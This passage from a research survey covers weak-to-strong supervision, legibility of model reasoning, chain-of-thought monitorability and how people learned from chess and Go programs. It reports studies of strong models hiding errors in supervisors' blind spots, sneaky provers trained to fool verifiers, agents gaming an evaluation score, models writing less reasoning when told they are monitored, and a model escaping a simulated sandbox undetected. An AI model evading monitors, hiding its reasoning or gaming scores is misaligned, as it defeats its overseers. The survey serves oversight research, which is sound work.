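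Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something like this can happen in a simplified network. Their strong model starts out with a small subspace that contains the direction of a useful feature, but the direction itself is not yet identified. Training on the weak model's outputs finds the direction. The number of steps depends on the size of the subspace rather than the whole space, so the strong model can learn the feature faster than the weak model did. Under some further conditions, the strong model also keeps its other features.

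But the proof assumes that the supervisor's neurons already point almost exactly along the feature, and it does not guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than the supervisor has. It therefore explains how a supervisor can draw out a concept it already has. The example with faces and tails better supports the idea that a supervisor can draw out a concept it lacks.

A more accurate supervisor does not always produce a better student. In the theory of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which covers linear students and squared error, the result depends mainly on which part of the supervisor's error the student inherits. In the simplest case, the student's error equals the error it would have if trained on true labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

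Suppose a supervisor has a squared error of 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student's error would be 2 if it trained on true labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part of the supervisor's error, training on the supervisor's labels gives it an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. The projection that stops a limited student from learning some of a strong teacher's knowledge can thus also keep a student from learning some of a weak supervisor's errors.

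Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that common methods can fail however much data there is. They treat a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call latent concepts, and alignment as a change in how often the model uses each. In label refinement, the strong model is given some of the supervisor's labelled examples in its prompt and then writes new labels to train on. To do this well, it has to infer the intended concept from those examples.

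If the strong model infers the wrong concept 10% of the time, a tenth of the new labels come from the wrong concept, however many labels it writes. Somerstep and colleagues prove that refinement generally leaves an error of this kind, as does training directly on weak labels. They also describe a procedure that would converge on the right answer, but it is idealised and may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their proofs depend on the mixture assumption. They allow for large gains from weak supervision, but rule out any general guarantee that more weak labels will close the gap.

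### Choosing which labels to trust

Recent methods get closer to the ceiling by discarding doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use questions with known answers to train a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The network then selects the supervisor's most trustworthy labels on different questions, and the student trains on those.

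In one comparison, the supervisor had 1 billion parameters and scored 43.1% on a mixture of science and social common-sense questions. These are the scores of a student with 13 billion parameters:

| Student's training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the trusted labels recovered 96% of the improvement that true labels gave. They measure improvement from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score, which was 43.1%. The PGR for trusted labels would be 99%, but even the untrained student would have a PGR of 81%, because it was already far better than its supervisor. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student needed very little help.

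On the mathematics test, the supervisor solved only about 4% of the problems. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 10.9% before training, 22.0% after training with trusted labels, and 22.9% after training with true labels. But randomly chosen labels also raised its score to 19.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which labels to trust.

This filter also relies on a weaker model, but it applies to training labels, whereas a teachability filter applies to the knowledge shown to people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it tends to select easier examples. The student still improved on test questions that the supervisor usually got wrong, so limiting the training examples to those the weak model could handle did not limit what the student could learn in the same way.

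### A PGR of 97%, found by AI agents

AI agents have also searched for better methods. At Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and reached a PGR of 23% on a set of chat data, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours across all agents, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

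According to The Decoder, a technology news site, nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, shared a forum and could submit their results to a server for evaluation. The task was to tell better chat responses from worse ones, much like the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had reached a PGR of only about 10%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and data differed, but the result shows that a low PGR on this kind of task is not inevitable.

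It is less clear how far the method generalises. gentic.news reports that the method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The agents were also optimising a score, and Anthropic's technical report describes them raising it in ways its researchers had not anticipated and did not want. A method chosen after many attempts to raise one score may work partly because it suits the particular models and data behind that score.

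### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

A student with a good average score may still make its remaining errors where they matter most. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* whether errors are concentrated in areas the supervisor doesn't know about, a pattern they call weak-to-strong deception.

They first trained both models on true labels to choose the more harmless of two responses. A model counted as knowing a case if it gave the correct choice a probability of at least 75%. This sorted the cases by whether both models, only one, or neither knew them. The researchers then trained the strong model on the supervisor's labels, with and without a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version of that objective, the strong model got an extra reward for harmful choices when it already leaned towards them. In a more realistic version,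 it also trained on examples of helpfulness.

The conflict causes a new error when the student gets a case right without it and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these new errors that fall on cases the strong model knew and the supervisor did not. If the conflict caused 100 new errors and 30 fell on such cases, the score would be 0.3. Errors on cases that neither model knew do not raise the score, although the supervisor could not have caught those either.

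On reward modelling, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the models grew. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when the student was given only the supervisor's choices and not its probabilities, and again with Llama 3 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The score does not measure intent, although its name suggests it does. When the strong model knows much more than its supervisor, more cases fall into the critical group, so even random errors would fall there more often. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect in one set of comparisons and found that the score grew faster than the critical group did. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

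Errors could also gather where the supervisor is unsure for a more ordinary reason, even if the student had not learned what the supervisor knows. A competing objective can change the student's choice more easily when the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability of 55% than when it gives it 95%. When the researchers kept only the supervisor's correct and confident labels, the scores did not improve. That also fits this explanation, because the uncertain cases then had no labels to counter the competing objective.

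Where the errors occur is a problem for an overseer, whatever their cause. Adding a model of intermediate strength between supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for a related pattern in other Llama models. They used a different measure and no conflicting objective, so the study is not a strict replication. They measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it gave the correct choice a probability below 25% while the unsure supervisor gave it between 25% and 75%. Across eight combinations of data and training method, this share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, and it was below 8% in six of them. The method that produced the highest share on one dataset produced only 7.3% on the other.

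The low figures are not very reassuring, because in the settings with the lowest shares the strong model's probabilities varied little and rarely fell as low as 25%, so hardly any error could count as confident. The main finding, that the share rises with the variance of the strong model's confidence, is therefore partly true by definition. Osooli and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. The 45.7% case does show that confident errors can gather in a supervisor's blind spot without a conflicting objective.

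### What the overseer still lacks

These experiments needed true labels for more than calculating the final score. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Trust functions learn from questions with known answers, and so does the selective method of Lang and colleagues. People supervising a system more capable than themselves might have such answers only for easier problems.

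Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot always make up for this. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, and only the truth differs. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. An overseer without true labels could not tell which situation applied, however many examples the models had labelled. In their setting, a limited number of true labels can be enough to tell.

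The difficulty is smaller when answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with Eve's encrypted messages. A preference between two long, complicated answers is harder to check.

Better answers also reveal little about the knowledge behind them. If a student trained by a weak chess player starts to choose moves its supervisor would not have, the supervisor sees only the moves, not the plan behind them or what else the student could do. The supervisor also had to pick chess as the task, and nobody can label examples of a capability they haven't thought of. An overseer may be able to draw out a capability that failed a teachability filter, but only if it knows what to ask for.

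## Legibility experiments: whether weaker models can follow and check stronger ones

A written reasoning trace gives an overseer more to examine than the answer alone, but it helps a weaker reader only if that reader can follow it or find its mistakes. Legibility experiments test this without training the reader.

### Finishing a stronger model's solution

Roytburg and colleagues measure legibility by transfer utility. They take a correct reasoning trace and cut it off after 2% of its steps, then after 4%, and so on up to 100%. At each cut, a weaker model reads the text so far, continues the reasoning and gives an answer. Transfer utility is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts.

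Suppose there are only five cuts, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. If the weaker model fails at the first two and succeeds at the other three, the trace scores 0.6. If the model succeeds only after reading the whole trace, the score is 0.2. A trace that opened with the answer would score 1 even if it explained nothing.

To catch such giveaways, Roytburg and colleagues note the cut at which the weaker model first answers each problem correctly, and calculate how evenly these points are spread:

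evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n,

where h(x) is the share of traces first solved at cut x and n is the number of cuts. With five traces and five cuts, the score is 1 if each trace first succeeds at a different cut, and 0 if they all succeed at the same one. A low score need not mean a giveaway, since the weaker model may have been able to solve the problems without help.

As a more direct check, they also recalculated transfer utility from only the text before the correct answer first appears. The new rankings of the stronger models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Revealing the answer early therefore explains little of the ranking.

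The study covers 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. The weaker models given these traces were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and a Llama model (1 billion).

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 |
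| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. That fits the two GPT-OSS models, but the next most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third for transfer utility. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, but the correlation calculated from the 12 overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that more capable models write less legible reasoning is weak.

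Trace length correlates more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716. Longer traces presumably skip fewer of the steps a weak reader needs. But length doesn't fully explain transfer utility, because the ranking stayed fairly similar after correcting for length.

Changing the reader made little difference. The two weak models' rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and a 7-billion-parameter reader gave similar results. In the distillation experiments, by contrast, the best lesson often depended on the student. A well-explained solution may suit many readers, but the study tested only small language models, not people.

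The comparison also includes only problems that all 12 models solved. This is fair, since no model is judged on easier problems than another, but it excludes every problem that only the strongest models can solve. An overseer therefore can't learn from these results whether a weak reader could follow a solution to a problem near the limit of a strong model's ability.

### Finding mistakes in a stronger model's reasoning

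A reader that can finish a correct solution may still fail to notice an incorrect one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked weak models to act as monitors and judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were real failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion.

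In mathematics, the monitors did better with models whose traces had higher transfer utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor and planted errors, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong. For genuine errors the correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.48 after correcting for length. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, precision again rose with transfer utility, but recall, the share of wrong traces that the monitor caught, did not. More legible traces thus led to fewer false alarms but did not help the monitor catch more errors, and catching errors would usually matter more to an overseer.

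On the science questions, no relation remained after the correction for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the monitors lacked the necessary facts. A monitor can recheck a line of arithmetic, but clear writing won't help it confirm a chemistry fact it doesn't know.

Planted errors may also misrepresent how well a monitor works. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.90 on planted errors and 0.85 on genuine ones. For traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, F1 fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on genuine ones.

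Part of that fall may occur because a more accurate model makes fewer errors, which lowers its monitor's precision even if the monitor is just as skilled. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of wrong traces and falsely flags 10% of correct ones. Its precision is 89% if half the traces are wrong, but 47% if a tenth are.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make legibility a goal of training. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training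 went on.

The remedy was a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Ideally, the verifier accepts all the prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one, including those written to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues work towards this in rounds:

1. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, with examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
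2. They train the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. They reset both models, add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start again.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. If the average is 2 and a solution scores 3, the helpful prover receives +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The sneaky prover receives the opposite. Either prover receives −1 for a solution that scores no better than average.

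The sneaky prover influences the helpful one through the verifier. For example, if the sneaky prover hides errors by skipping steps, the verifier can learn to give lower scores to solutions that skip steps, and the helpful prover then gets a higher reward for writing every step out.

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. Contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The contractors were not involved in the training, so this is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least for school mathematics under time pressure.

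The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for contractors to spot, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at misleading people.

The results also depended on the gap between the models. The game worked with a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these failures, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

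Even at its best, the helpful prover solved fewer test problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. This loss is called the legibility tax.

### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a small verifier while keeping the same answers. The translator also has a "sneaky" role, where it sees the true answer and argues for a wrong one.

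The solver and translator both started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. These are the scores on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could lose very little accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less clear, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax.

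It's also uncertain how much more legible the translations are. They generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. On those, a translator that keeps the solver's answer has to argue for a wrong answer, and the training reward only partly discourages it from doing so convincingly.

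A translation counts as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, so the translator can reach that answer by a different method. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check the answer, from an account of how the model reasoned. An argument written afterwards is enough to check an answer, but it may reveal little about what the model can do or why it chose an action.

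### Clearer wording or easier solutions

When people are shown the clearest of several correct solutions to a problem, they still see that the model can solve it, though they may not see the method it would otherwise have used. Showing people only the problems whose solutions a weak reader can follow is much closer to a teachability filter, and could hide a whole ability from them.

Training may have steered the prover away from solutions that are hard to explain, or it may have made the prover somewhat worse at everything. We can't tell which from the legibility tax alone. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and suggest that this may be because it shared its parameters with the sneaky prover. If so, the drop in accuracy would be general and unrelated to how easy a solution is to explain.

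Researchers could tell these apart by checking which problems the model stops solving after legibility training. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when trained for correctness and 60 when trained for legibility. If the 20 lost problems mostly had original solutions that weak readers could not follow, legibility training has favoured what is easy to explain. If the losses are spread evenly across solutions that were easy and hard to follow, the drop from 80 to 60 is not evidence of this.

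Kim and Lee's translator holds the answer fixed, which allows another test. Researchers could give it only correct solutions, allow it many attempts, and count the solutions it never makes convincing to a verifier that reliably rejects false arguments. A legibility filter would reject these solutions. If the translator does convince the verifier, the obstacle was the original presentation or method, and comparing the arguments before and after translation would show which.

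School mathematics is a poor place to look for such failures, since nearly every problem has a short explanation. A better test would use problems that only the strongest models can solve, which the transfer utility study leaves out. The answers would need independent confirmation, such as a formal proof checked by computer.

### Hard problems solved without visible working

All these methods need the stronger model to write something down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

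One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty estimated as the time a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技 about the test, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

If a model answers such a problem without writing out any working, a weak reader has nothing to continue, and transfer utility falls to the reader's score without help. The answers still show the ability, but if nobody had thought to test for it, the text would give no hint that it existed.

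The trend seems to follow from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without visible steps when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning that the base models predict text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of this link. Some design changes also help models reason without visible steps. A looped transformer, for example, passes its signals through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work between one written word and the next. According to press reports that draganover mentions, GPT-6 Astra has this design.

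A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, so these results do not measure how much reasoning is missing in ordinary use. OpenAI treats the ability to reason without visible steps as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. Its second proxy is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control.

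In March 2026, OpenAI had found that models had little control over their chains of thought, as the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. AISI later asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this without being instructed to. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

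An overseer who loses the reasoning text has to rely on the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than without it in almost every setting. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models trying to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all its runs, so at most about 16% of them ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

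One way to keep more of a model's work in the text is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. The earlier OpenAI study found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This is also a kind of legibility tax, but in the form of extra compute rather than lower accuracy.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader with unlimited ability to interpret it, so in principle a private shorthand could be rewarded as highly as plain English. A reward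 based on what a weak reader can use would rule out the shorthand, but it might also favour reasoning that is simple enough for that reader.

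## Human learners: what people have absorbed from machines

Small networks are only proxies for the people who are meant to learn from strong systems. The direct evidence about people comes from a trial with chess grandmasters, two laboratory experiments, and the records of professional Go and chess games.

### The grandmaster trial

Schut and colleagues taught some of the chess concepts that had passed their filter to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

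| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players studied different concepts, 13 in total. They improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The detour takes White an extra move, but it draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice if the black pawn is on h6, but is lost otherwise. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before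 the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no control group, unlike the experiment with student networks. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, since there were only four per concept. Watching AlphaZero choose strange moves may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would help settle the question.

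A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A player could therefore gain points by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would do, or lose them by finding a different move that was just as good. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may also understate what they had learned.

The reported precision is too high. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts. But players solve whole puzzles, which limits how small the spread can be. With 8 improvements and 2 declines, the smallest spread occurs if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed level and two lost one. The standard deviation is then about 1.14, and the standard error is

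1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32.

Every other pattern that fits the published counts gives a larger figure, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the roughly 7 that the reported figure implies. The grandmasters probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept.

The grandmasters saw only concepts that a student network had already learned, so the trial can't show whether learnability by a network predicts learnability by people. This is its main limitation as a test of the filter. Suppose the grandmasters had also studied 13 concepts that the network failed to learn. The network's result would have been a good guide to what people can learn if they had improved on only one of those, but useless if they had improved on 8 of them as well.

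### Passing on a machine's strategy

A grandmaster who learns an idea may never teach it to anyone else. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people could keep passing on a machine's discovery after the machine was removed. The 1,155 participants played a game on boards of 12 linked points. Each player had ten moves, and each move along a link changed the score by −50 to +400.

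The game worked against the common human habit of avoiding immediate losses. A player who always took the most rewarding next link could earn at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. Reaching the links worth 400 points meant first taking three losses of 50, but a player who did so could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. A small neural network discovered this strategy within about five minutes by practising on 1,000 boards.

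The participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all later players were human. Each new player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The player then watched that person or machine play four boards, copied the moves and tried the same boards alone. Finally, the player had to solve new boards, where memorising a route would not help.

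In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, people in every generation learned the strategy. In the other 6, it eventually disappeared. In the 15 populations without machines, only one player discovered it, and four others in that player's population learned it.

About 87% of learners chose the highest scorer available, which helped the strategy spread. The average advantage of the populations that started with machines still fell, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last. In each generation, roughly 30–50% of the human players in these populations described the strategy in writing. Many players therefore either had not learned it or could not put it into words.

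### Strategies that people could not pass on

Brinkmann and colleagues picked a task on which people might succeed, so the figure of 9 in 15 doesn't estimate how often people can absorb machine discoveries. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help from machines. Strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves proved too complex for people to learn and pass on. The researchers settled on a task between these extremes.

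Unlike the grandmaster trial, the pilots include strategies that people failed to learn. Researchers could teach the same strategies to a weak network. If the network failed on the same ones as people, it would be a reasonable stand-in for them, at least in this game.

Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated 20 generations of 20 agents and varied how hard the better strategy was to discover and to pass on. Machines in the first generation extended what later agents could do, but only if the strategy was easy enough to transmit. Hard strategies died out, especially when agents were bad at recognising who was doing well or when luck had a large effect on scores. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not independent evidence about people. But they suggest that a population can also lose useful knowledge because its advantage is hard to see, which a teachability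 filter would miss because it measures only how hard the knowledge is to learn.

Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold better than people can, as an example of a discovery that people have not absorbed. They think its discoveries have "not (yet)" given people new intuitions, and they class it as both unlearnable and impossible for people to preserve on their own. This is their judgment of the current situation, not an experimental result, and "yet" leaves open whether a better teaching method would change it.

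A teachability filter with human students would presumably reject whatever AlphaFold has learned about protein folding that people can't learn. People would still notice the capability, because scientists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured structures. Teaching people that knowledge may be impossible for now, but for oversight they can still find out how good the system is and where it fails.

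### When an idea goes against human habits

An earlier experiment with a similar game had a less encouraging result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) arranged players in chains of eight. Each player saw the previous player's solution to a board, then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm tuned to play about as well as a person overall but to accept a large loss more readily.

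On boards where this willingness helped, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in all-human chains. The next person gained about 13 points, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing.

The players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with the same score, even though they did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm. In the all-human chains, players also copied less from solutions that contained large losses. The most likely explanation is that they disliked the moves themselves.

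Both experiments asked people to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is not a difficult idea. The strategy lasted much better in the 2026 experiment, where learners could choose the best of five players, repeated that player's moves before trying a board alone and stood to gain more from the strategy. Any of these differences could be the reason. People may therefore fail to adopt a machine's discovery because it conflicts with their habits, even when they could easily understand it. If so, a filter based on what people readily adopt would tend to reject the ideas least like human thinking.

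### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers the clearest evidence from outside the laboratory. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

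Professional players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs arrived, the move that left the known sequence was about 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse.

Some of them had surely memorised moves from the programs, but Shin and colleagues found several signs that memorisation was not the whole explanation:

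- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left every recorded sequence by move 21.
- Players responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

Together, the three results suggest that professionals learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, though a player could still have memorised a program's second choice or a local pattern that recurs on many boards.

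### Access to the programs

Seeing a machine's moves may not be enough to learn from it. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared two events using a record of 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. After March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's moves but had to guess the reasons for them. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, showed its candidate moves, the chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation.

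The gap between the professionals' moves and the program's choices barely narrowed after the first event, but narrowed markedly after the second. Nearly all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, and the gap for moves 51 to 140 hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the middle of the game may be too complex, and vary too much between matches, for players to learn new strategies there.

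They attribute the difference between the two events to players seeing the machine's reasoning. That is plausible, but players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, whereas before they had only AlphaGo's games to study. The extra practice and feedback may have mattered as much as seeing the reasoning.

South Korea's mandatory military service created a natural experiment. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, so some professional Go players had no access to Go programs when Leela Zero appeared. Only the players with access improved significantly after its release. This is good evidence that the programs contributed to the improvement, since a general change in professional Go should have affected both groups. However, soldiers presumably also had less time for ordinary study, so the comparison may overstate the programs' effect.

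The benefit also varied from player to player. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found that young players improved more than older ones, and less skilled players more than the best. The original abstract also reported larger gains in countries with more exposure to AI. Young players might learn new ideas more easily, or they might spend more time with the programs. A filter that relied on a single human student could therefore give different results for a teenager and a veteran.

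### A weaker effect in chess

Elite chess players have had strong programs for much longer, and the effect of the newest ones is harder to see. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used the program Stockfish to judge 11.6 million moves from elite games between 1985 and 2021. It looked separately at the top 20 players of any age, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65.

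The top players improved gradually. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers and the internet gave them access to strong programs and large collections of games. Programs based on neural networks, such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, had no visible effect on the quality of the top players' moves. The over-65s improved from the mid-2010s, but their improvement began before these programs arrived, and data on them were sparse in earlier years.

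Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style. From 2018, he gave up material more often for long-term advantages. He also went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were, on average, slightly less accurate than at his peak in the early 2010s. A player may therefore absorb a machine's ideas without showing improvement on a general measure of quality, such as average accuracy.

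Bilalić and colleagues think chess players may have had less to gain from neural-network programs than Go players did. The best chess programs were already about 200 Elo points ahead of the best people before neural networks arrived, and the new programs added fewer than 30 points. The best earlier Go program was rated around 2,000, far below the top human rating of almost 4,000. AlphaZero then took Go programs above 5,000, so Go players could suddenly learn from a program much stronger than any before it.

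The chess study also left out the first ten moves of every game, because elite players know the standard openings so well. It would therefore miss new ideas in the opening. In Go, players improved most in the early moves.

### Ideas that nobody took up

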